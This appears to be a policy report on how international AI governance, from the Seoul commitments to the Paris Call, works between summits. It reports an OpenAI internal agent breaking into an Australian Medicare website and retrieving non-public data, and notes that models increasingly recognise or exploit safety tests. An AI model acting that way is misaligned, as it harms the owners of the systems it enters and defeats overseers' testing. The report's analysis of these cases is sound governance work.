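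The second commitment is for companies to strengthen their tests of how well AI systems work in different languages and cultures. This affects safety as well as usefulness, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues call the requirement clear, though nonbinding, and credit years of research and advocacy for it (*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, 2026).

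Companies can choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. This makes the promise easier to accept, but it also makes the results harder to compare. If one company reports 80% accuracy in Tamil and another 70%, a reader cannot tell which model is better unless both used the same test.

Neither of the New Delhi commitments appears to have a deadline, a common format or a duty to report to anyone. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments at least had to publish a specific kind of document by a set date. Without a deadline, the New Delhi signatories can delay indefinitely without breaking their commitments, and a company that already publishes usage figures could meet the first one without doing anything new. Switzerland could fix part of this by asking the signatories to present their first results in Geneva.

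### Reporting under the Hiroshima code

The G7 has a more regular system for a similar set of promises. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor who was applying the code. In response, the OECD launched a standard questionnaire on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Organisations describe how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

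The first 19 reports came out that April (OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*), and the first round eventually reached 25. In May 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler version with different questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use them. By 19 November organisations had filed another 35 reports, bringing the total on the OECD list to 60.

The growth is a poor measure of participation by frontier AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere have filed reports in 2026, but so have the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Neither Meta nor xAI appears on the list for either round.

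Many promised reports have also yet to appear. When the OECD launched the new version, it named more than 50 organisations that had promised to use it (OECD, 2026). About 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list by late November. Mistral AI, which had also missed the Seoul deadline, was among those without one. More reports may follow, since organisations can submit them at any time and the OECD published most of the 2026 ones together on 2 October. But organisations had to submit by 1 September to be included in the OECD's next analysis.

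The larger weakness is that nobody verifies the answers. The OECD publishes reports without checking them, and the organisations alone are responsible for their accuracy. Recognition under the scheme's brand does not certify that an organisation follows the code. Readers learn what a company was willing to say in public, which is useful mainly if a journalist, regulator or former employee can later show it was untrue.

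Still, the OECD asks all participants the same questions, keeps their replies in one place through a permanent office, and invites organisations to update them every year. This makes it easy to see who has not replied. The Seoul commitments lack these arrangements, so outside groups like METR had to collect and track the frameworks themselves, and readers have to compare documents with different structures and definitions.

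### Who will keep the list

In July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) followed up its earlier promise to track summit commitments by announcing an online platform, the Global AI Progress Hub, and an annual report that will assess the evidence collected there. The platform will cover actions that come out of international summits and will open to the public in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit in June.

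The plan relies heavily on organisations documenting their own actions and progress, so it could have the same problem as the OECD's reports, which is that the companies with the least progress to report have the least reason to contribute. The annual report could correct for this if its authors also looked for evidence elsewhere, as the G20 researchers in Toronto do, and named companies that had done nothing. Partnership on AI describes the report as independent, with a method guided by people from several sectors, but has not yet published any results. The early contributions it has announced came from its own partners, including a BBC content studio and a programme on AI for middle powers, and provide little evidence of whether developers kept their summit promises.

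The summits have made almost no use of the record that others have assembled. The Paris meeting was the natural place to review the companies' frameworks and ask for the missing ones, but apparently no such review took place, and new American and British objections to the main statement drew attention elsewhere. Governments had promised in Seoul to prepare proposals on severe AI risks, but they agreed on no thresholds in Paris. Each company therefore still decides for itself which risks are intolerable, and can change that decision.

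At the New Delhi summit, governments had a year's worth of frameworks to discuss and a published study of the frameworks' weaknesses, but their declaration did not mention the Seoul commitments. When leaders meet at the Geneva summit in June 2027, signatories that still have no framework will be more than two years late.

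## Scientific reports and joint testing that continue between summits

Some of the work that continues between summits does not depend on the host. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, has kept to its schedule better than many of the companies that signed in Seoul have kept to theirs. The first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit and the second shortly before New Delhi. Government testing institutes have also worked together since 2024, and the UN now has a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI.

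### How the report comes together

A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Bengio chaired the team, and the lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members. The countries include China, as well as Switzerland and the UAE, which will host the next two summits. The United States is not among them, although many of the writers work at American universities.

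Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, to civil society organisations, and to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they make no policy recommendations. A government can object to a finding, but it can't hold up the text by marking the sentence as not yet agreed.

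The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, according to a press release from the office of the report's chair, and owns the copyright. Nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, and the other five work at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Britain therefore probably pays most of the cost.

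A full edition of the International AI Safety Report takes about a year, and planning for the second began in February 2025, a month after the first came out. The writers soon found this too slow. The *First Key Update* (2025), a shorter paper on recent changes in what AI can do, came out in October and explained that significant changes could happen within months or even weeks. The *Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

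Later figures support their reasoning. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the UN's scientific panel estimated that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that pace, it grows roughly three- to eightfold in a year (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8). In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Officials who still relied on that figure at the end of the year would have greatly underestimated what agents could do.

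The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the first. It leaves out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, partly to complement the UN panel's work. It also reports that safety testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it, which means a test can miss a dangerous ability.

No Key Update appears to have come out in 2026, and there is no public agreement on a third edition. If a third edition took a year to produce, as the second did, planning would have had to start by June 2026 for it to be ready for the Geneva summit. Planning may have started without an announcement.

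### Ten institutes and three joint tests

UK AISI also belongs to a network of government testing bodies that began work in November 2024. The other members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network therefore includes the hosts of the first three summits but not the later hosts, India, Switzerland and the UAE.

The members first called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UKTN, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*, 2025). The American member had already dropped "safety" from its name. NIST (2026), the US standards agency to which it belongs, wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The new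 name may have made it easier for the Americans to stay.

Members meet alongside larger events, such as AI research conferences in San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026, so they don't need a summit host to invite them. Their most substantial shared work has been three joint tests, starting with a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes part of it.

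The July 2025 test was of agents, which are AI systems that plan their own steps and use software tools to carry out a task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands, the first led by Singapore. In that strand, testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Two other models rated how safely the agents behaved, and human reviewers then checked those ratings.

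The agents passed about 40% of the tests in English. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise in which models only had to hold a conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The judge models disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time and were more lenient in most languages.

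The UK led the other strand, on hacking. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two public sets of hacking exercises on two open models, then varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could work through, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed. A faulty test can make a dangerous model look harmless, which is a problem for any government that wants to set a limit on hacking ability.

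The members did not share control equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July test, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is a wealthy country, so a lack of national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether either country's institute had wanted a larger role.

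They also found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025, which the United States did not join. Singapore and South Korea did run a smaller follow-up by themselves. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes their tests of agents on 12 routine jobs, such as onboarding a new employee, to see whether sensitive data leaked when nobody was attacking the system.

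In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises testers to check automated scores against human judgement, which fits what they had learned a year earlier. But the guide covers only automated tests and leaves out agents, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Agents are a priority for the next guides, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

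### What the network loses without China

By the UN panel's count, China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, second to the United States with about 75%. Yet no Chinese institute belongs to the network. Mandarin was one of the nine languages in the July 2025 test, but the testers had no Chinese government colleagues to help them interpret the results.

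Chinese organisations are developing their own tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists a safety benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models.

Network members have learned that small changes in method can greatly alter a test's result, so separate tests are hard to compare. If British and Chinese testers reached different conclusions about the same model, their governments would have no agreed way to find out whether the testing methods caused the difference. Still, admitting China to the network would be difficult, because governments are unlikely to share their most sensitive tests of hacking or weapons knowledge with a rival.

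Scientists have stayed in closer contact than the testing institutes have. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing are senior advisers to Bengio's report and sit with him on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Agreeing on what to study is easier than sharing test results, but these contacts at least give both sides people to call.

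India's absence from the network has a more immediate effect on testing. Adan and colleagues report that automated judging in the July 2025 test was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The first two are major Indian languages, but no Indian institute was there to check the results or correct the method. The Swiss organisers of the Geneva summit can invite the network to present its work, but Switzerland has no institute in it to influence what members test beforehand.

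### The UN's panel and dialogue

The newest arrangements are open to every UN member state. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it with companies, researchers and civil society at the Dialogue.

The panel has 40 members from 33 countries. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members started in February 2026 and had less than five months to write a first report. At a General Assembly briefing in June, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio said the members had split into seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to human rights and child safety. Most members attended two or three meetings a week, and the panel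 met in person in Madrid in April.

The UN scientific panel released its preliminary report on 1 July (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The first full annual report is due in 2027, and the panel will publish shorter papers on subjects such as child safety in the meantime. Ressa told governments that because 40 people had to agree, the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Bengio's other team doesn't need agreement on that scale, so it may be able to write more pointedly about frontier AI, but the UN panel has a wider range of members and a formal audience of 193 governments.

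The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, which Tanner and colleagues describe as working-level participation. In consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI skills and resources as their top priority, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue may therefore drift away from frontier risks, as the summits did.

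The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, write a summary of the meeting, and governments do not negotiate a text. The summary was published by 9 September, at most about nine weeks after the meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* suggests that some readers had grown impatient. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, so a nine-week wait would be about a fifth of the time between the two meetings.

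Staffing and funding are uncertain. The UN has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to coordinate its work on AI, but allocated no new regular funding to the Dialogue (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The Dialogue therefore relies on voluntary contributions and existing UN staff. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings. The panel's mandate runs for three years, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue.

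### Why the work has continued

One likely reason the reports and joint testing continue between summits is that a standing institution pays the people who do the work. This explanation best fits Bengio's report, whose British funding continued through a change of government in 2024 and several changes of summit host. The Paris governance group, which had no staff paid in this way, never published its review.

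The explanation fits the network less well. Its members ran three joint tests in about eight months. The institutes still exist, but they have apparently published no further joint exercise involving the whole network in the sixteen months since. A regular budget keeps testers in their jobs, but each institute's managers decide how much time to spend on shared work. The UN bodies are too new to be evidence either way, since in December 2026 the panel was ten months old and the Dialogue had met once.

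This work also continues more easily because it needs little agreement between governments. Nine members ran the July 2025 test without the United States and still collected useful results. The Paris statement, by contrast, lost much of its political value without American and British support.

Bengio also provides continuity, because he chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. But he campaigns as well. In September 2026, he told members of the UN Security Council that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and had to act (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Governments that disagree may become less willing to accept his reports as neutral, even though many other people write and review them.

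Regular funding also creates a weakness when much of it comes from one government.

| Body | Main support | What a withdrawal could remove |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | British government | Nine of 14 secretariat staff, and the government that commissions the report |
| Network of testing institutes | Each member's own government | Britain and Singapore have helped lead all three joint tests; the US institute has testing agreements with five leading developers |
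| UN panel and Dialogue | UN staff and voluntary contributions | Money for meetings, depending on the donor |

The report is the most vulnerable to a single government's withdrawal. If Britain withdrew, Mila could perhaps produce a smaller edition, and the open licence would let it reuse the existing text. But a research institute would probably have more trouble than a government getting 29 countries to nominate experts. Several governments could share the cost now, while the secretariat is still in place. The network could similarly rely less on a few members by letting more of them run models and lead part of a test, which Adan and colleagues recommend for reasons of fairness.

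### From evidence to decisions

Reliable funding can keep reports coming without changing what governments do. Neither Bengio's report nor the UN panel recommends policies. The panel's co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its evidence. Without recommendations, governments with different policies can accept the findings more easily, but they can also praise a report and do nothing about it. The Dialogue gives the UN panel a regular audience but cannot negotiate commitments. No rule requires leaders at the AI summits, who can make commitments, to respond to Bengio's report.

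Some lawmakers have used the International AI Safety Report without being instructed to in a summit declaration. Tanner and colleagues write that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw partly on the report. Participants in a private discussion they organised also said that the report's categories of risk, such as misuse and malfunction, appear in Chinese AI law.

A more basic obstacle for testing institutes is that they often need a company's permission to examine a model before its release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system in which developers can give the American government up to 30 days of early access, though Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't directly mention testing. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of legal powers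 to gain access to models among the gaps in the country's AI rules. The British government supports much of this research but still has to rely on companies to give its testers access.

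## Acting quickly when frontier AI changes between summits

Governments that rely on companies for access to AI models also rely on them to report what those models have done. In September 2026, OpenAI told an Australian government agency that an OpenAI agent had broken into an official website in June. The disclosure came nearly seven months after the New Delhi summit and more than nine months before the Geneva summit.

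### How much changes between two summits

METR, which tracks companies' safety frameworks, also publishes a widely used measure of AI progress called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do a task that the model is likely to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times paid professionals as they attempt more than a hundred software tasks, then runs each model on each task six times. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the tasks take humans, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

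The time horizon has grown exponentially, so its pace can be expressed as the number of months it takes to double. From 2019 to early 2025 that was about seven months. The UN's scientific panel gives a range of four to seven months, according to Tanner and colleagues. The change between two summits is then simple to calculate:

doublings = months between summits / months per doubling

growth in task length = 2^doublings

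For the 16 months from New Delhi to Geneva, a four-month doubling time gives 16 / 4 = 4 doublings, which is a 16-fold increase (2^4 = 16). The table repeats this calculation for each gap between summits, with the gaps rounded to whole months. It also includes a three-month doubling time, in case progress is faster than the panel's range.

| Gap | Months | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
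|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 7 | 1.0 doublings (2×) | 1.8 (3.4×) | 2.3 (5×) |
| Seoul to Paris | 9 | 1.3 (2.4×) | 2.3 (4.8×) | 3.0 (8×) |
| Paris to New Delhi | 12 | 1.7 (3.3×) | 3.0 (8×) | 4.0 (16×) |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 16 | 2.3 (4.9×) | 4.0 (16×) | 5.3 (40×) |

The gaps between summits have a little more than doubled since 2023, but AI progress compounds over each gap. If the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling every seven months at the start of the series and doubles every four months now, it doubled between the first two summits and will grow sixteenfold between New Delhi and Geneva. If a model could complete a one-hour task during the New Delhi summit, its successor at Geneva could complete a task that takes two working days.

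The doubling time is the more reliable part of this calculation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times, including tasks that some or all of the humans had failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even a 10% change in the doubling time matters over a long gap. A doubling time of 3.6 months instead of four would mean about 22-fold growth before Geneva, and 4.4 months would mean about 12-fold.

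The measure also has limits that matter to governments. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. A doubling of the horizon therefore does not mean a doubling of danger. In May 2026, on the day it listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR began warning that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. In November, another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

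A promise to publish a safety framework means much the same after four doublings, but a threshold or a test may not. Bengio's team published Key Updates to keep governments informed, but these do not bring governments together to make decisions.

### Two months with Mythos Preview

In April 2026, less than ten weeks after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking abilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

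Anthropic said at the time that it had been discussing the model with American officials, and Britain's AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model that month. Both governments already had relationships with the company. Most of the governments that had just endorsed the New Delhi Declaration had no such relationship, and no summit agreement entitled them to hear about the model early. The Seoul commitments let companies share confidential details with their home governments "as appropriate", but included no promise to share them with foreign governments whose hospitals or power grids might run the same vulnerable software.

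Governments had little time to respond jointly. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. Governments therefore had about two months to ask which systems needed repair first and who could get help from the programme. Meetings held every six months would probably have fallen outside that period.

The American government responded alone. On 2 June President Trump signed the order that set up voluntary early access to new models. Tanner and colleagues write that it also told the Treasury to create a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, where officials and companies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Treasury leads on early access with the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency. NIST, whose testing centre represents the United States in the international network, is only consulted.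 A foreign official who contacts the network's American member about a dangerous model might therefore reach the wrong office.

There is no public sign that India, the most recent host, or Switzerland, the next one, called the other governments together about Mythos Preview. Neither had a duty to do so. The case was fairly favourable, because the company had found the danger itself, announced it and held back the model.

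### Three months from the breach to the prime minister

The Medicare breach was a harder test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health body, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

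OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

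| Stage | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents as they work |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days | A deadline for warning the victim |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A named contact who answers at any hour |

The Australian government was responsible for about a tenth of the 92-day delay. A treaty on alerts could have shortened the second and third stages, but more than half of the delay may have come before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach and could report it.

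*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported Anthony Albanese's anger at the wait. According to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The article adds that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

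The published timeline does not mention any channel connected with the AI summits. Australia had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and its AI Safety Institute belongs to the same testing network as its American and British counterparts. Yet the institute heard only on the ninth day, the same day as the prime minister's office. Nobody had told OpenAI to contact the institute, so the company used an address anyone could find online.

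G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June and held a working lunch with executives from OpenAI and other AI companies. Tanner and colleagues list sharing information about incidents among the summit's main AI subjects. The agent broke into the Medicare site about a day after the summit ended. To help Australia, which isn't a G7 member, the talks would have had to produce a working system before then.

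### What the Paris Call promises

Leaders began to act together that autumn, though outside the summit series. On 22 September the Dutch government published a call by leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The UN Security Council discussed AI the next day. On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris, which about 50 people joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

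Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has three parts. In the first, governments, researchers and companies promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish results that are not sensitive. In the second, they accept responsibility according to their role, and developers promise to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. This promise covers systems like the agent in the Medicare case. In the third, all of them commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems".

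The signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but their wording is weaker on the details. They only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for classifying incidents consistently and sharing timely information about serious ones between companies, between governments, or between the two. They also see value in exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. They do not say what counts as serious or timely, or whom to contact.

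It is therefore hard to say whether OpenAI would have broken the Paris Call in June if it had already signed. OpenAI did warn the victim, and "timely" is vague. California's frontier AI law is more specific. It generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, although the Medicare breach might not meet the law's definition of one.

The list of signatories is still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups, and is still open to others. The Dutch government's copy, posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan.

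The wording also differs between copies. In the Dutch copy and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results in four areas, the last being verification. The Canadian copy omits the word "verification", which matters because verification means checking whether others do what they promised. A secretariat would have settled on one version before anyone published it.

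The gaps in membership are more serious. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked means of enforcement. Australia, Switzerland and the UAE are on neither list. This means the hosts of the next two summits, Switzerland and the UAE, have not promised to build on the Call.

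Still, the Paris Call was quicker than waiting for Geneva, and it cites the Seoul commitments, which the New Delhi Declaration does not. Its supporters may also be able to pursue it at the G20. Britain will hold the presidency in 2027 and wants to take international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

### Meeting more often

Velasco and colleagues propose interim meetings of ministers and technical experts, which could take up new scientific findings and urgent subjects before the next summit.

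One meeting halfway between New Delhi and Geneva would have left two gaps of eight months. With a four-month doubling time, task length would grow fourfold in each gap, instead of sixteenfold over the whole period. To keep growth between meetings to roughly one doubling, ministers would have to meet twice between the summits if the doubling time is seven months, or three times if it is four.

At Bletchley, the organisers announced that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, before the next full meeting in France. The Seoul summit grew beyond that plan, but its leaders still met by video. Although it was intended as an interim meeting, it produced the companies' safety commitments, which are probably the most concrete promises of the series. It helped that the Paris summit was already planned, because the companies could promise to deliver their frameworks there.

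More meetings would also mean more work. If each one had to end with a declaration, officials would spend the months before it bargaining over wording, and the talks in Bonn show how slow reaching consensus can be. A technical meeting could instead end with a short summary by its chair, as the UN Dialogue did. The Swiss could hold one alongside an event that officials already plan to attend, such as the Dialogue's session in New York in May 2027. That would be late in the preparations for Geneva, but governments could still share what they know about recent incidents before leaders arrive.

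Scheduled meetings do little to help in an emergency. If an event happened at a random time in the four gaps between summits, the next summit would be about six months away on average. Adding a meeting halfway through each gap would cut the average wait to three months, which is how long the Medicare news took to reach the prime minister's office.

### When governments have to warn each other

Nuclear accidents led to a much stronger duty to warn. The reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it came into force in October.

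The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries that could be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then follow up with details such as the likely cause, the weather and the measures taken. Each government names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one open around the clock.

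Several of these features would transfer to AI. Governments could name contacts in an afternoon, and Australia's experience suggests that this alone would save about a week. The convention also requires governments to report accidents at private facilities under their control. A similar rule for AI would have required the United States to warn Australia about OpenAI's agent, but the US government would first have needed a law requiring the company to report the breach to it.

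Even a legal duty does not guarantee a warning. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, probably to the Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russian authorities denied that the plant was the source. Other countries still knew something had happened because their instruments could detect the radioactive material as it drifted. By contrast, the Australian agency does not appear to have detected the intrusion until OpenAI told it, so a company that wanted to hide a similar breach might succeed.

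An arrangement can also include a duty to warn governments without obliging them to meet. After food prices jumped in 2007–2008 and again in 2010, G20 agriculture ministers set up the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) in 2011 to share data on wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. It includes a Rapid Response Forum, in which senior officials can confer when markets look abnormal. A small secretariat at the UN's food agency in Rome gathers the data, but governments decide whether to meet.

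The first test came in the summer of 2012, when a drought in the United States pushed maize and soybean prices to record levels. Officials from France, Mexico and the United States discussed calling the forum but decided against it, even though this seemed to be the kind of case it was created for. The decision may have been sensible, because wheat and rice supplies were adequate, the shared data made that clear, and an emergency session could have alarmed traders.

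AMIS members can also act without consulting each other. India, a member, suddenly banned most wheat exports in May 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine was already disrupting supplies, and the forum had no power to stop the ban.

For AI, governments could agree in advance on which events require a meeting, so that nobody has to decide at the time whether an event is serious enough. For example, an AI system's unauthorised entry into another government's computers could oblige the contacts to hold a call within three days. The Medicare breach would have met that condition. Mythos Preview would not have, because it involved a dangerous ability rather than an incident. A second trigger could cover that case, such as a company's decision to withhold a model because of what it can do.

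### The G20's emergency summit of March 2020

Leaders can also meet quickly without a trigger. The World Health Organization (WHO) called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and G20 leaders held an emergency video summit on 26 March, chaired by Saudi Arabia. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping both took part, despite their governments' dispute over the virus.

The leaders said they were injecting more than $5 trillion into the world economy. Much of that was national spending that governments had announced or would have approved anyway. Finance ministers and central bank governors took a more distinctive step on 15 April, when they agreed to let the poorest countries suspend debt payments to other governments. Forty-eight countries used the scheme to postpone about $13 billion in payments.

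Four days after the debt deal, G20 health ministers met but failed to issue a joint statement because the United States objected to language supporting the WHO. The finance ministers had a long-established group of deputies, access to money and a problem that existing tools could address, whereas the health ministers had fewer shared tools and faced the main political dispute of the month.

The emergency summit was organized faster than any scheduled meeting, but it still took place eight weeks after the WHO declared its highest level of international alarm. Leaders may not make time for an emergency meeting until they see damage in their own countries. The summit also depended on arrangements that the AI summits lack. The Saudi presidency knew whom to invite, and every government already had a sherpa it could contact. For an emergency AI meeting, Switzerland would have to decide whether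 to invite the ten governments and the EU that endorsed the Seoul Declaration, the roughly 90 endorsers from New Delhi, or some other group.

### Rules that experts can update

Some rules could change without a meeting of leaders or ministers. Governments would put a general promise, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, in a declaration and the details in a technical annex. The annex could list the tests, the levels of ability that call for extra safeguards, and the types of incident that companies must report. A panel of experts would revise the annex, and the changes would take effect unless a set number of governments objected by a deadline.

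The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its members speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its lists without asking every parliament to ratify the change. Members try for consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the rich members and most of the poorer ones. The new schedule binds all members about six months later.

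Six months is quick for a treaty but longer than the shorter estimates of the doubling time for AI task length. A change to the Chemical Weapons Convention took longer. In March 2018 attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the convention's lists did not cover. Members added Novichoks to the lists in November 2019 through a simplified procedure, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If AI task length doubled every four months, it would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

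That delay was partly legal and partly political, since Russia was both a member and the chief suspect. An annex to a voluntary AI declaration would face fewer legal steps. The testing network could draft one from its shared tests, and the signatories of the Paris Call already want common technical standards that keep pace with the models. But governments outside the network, such as China and India, would have little reason to accept its changes automatically. They might object, as some delegates at the climate talks did when a panel set carbon-market standards without them. Experts could also weaken an annex, especially if most of them came from the companies it covered.

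### False alarms, secrets and rivals

A fast alert system will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of agent runs. If an automated search wrongly flagged only one run in a million, it would produce a thousand false alarms for every billion runs. Companies would have to check these before calling foreign governments, and that takes time. Services Australia, for example, took five days from the email to confirm a real weakness.

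Nuclear authorities deal with part of this problem through a public severity scale, on which Chernobyl and Fukushima are at the highest level, 7. A similar scale for AI could let a company send the victim a low-level, unconfirmed warning within hours and save calls between ministers for confirmed cases. A false alarm at the lower level would take up some of a few officials' time, which is much less disruptive than an emergency summit called by mistake. The Paris Call's plan to classify incidents in the same way could lead to such a scale.

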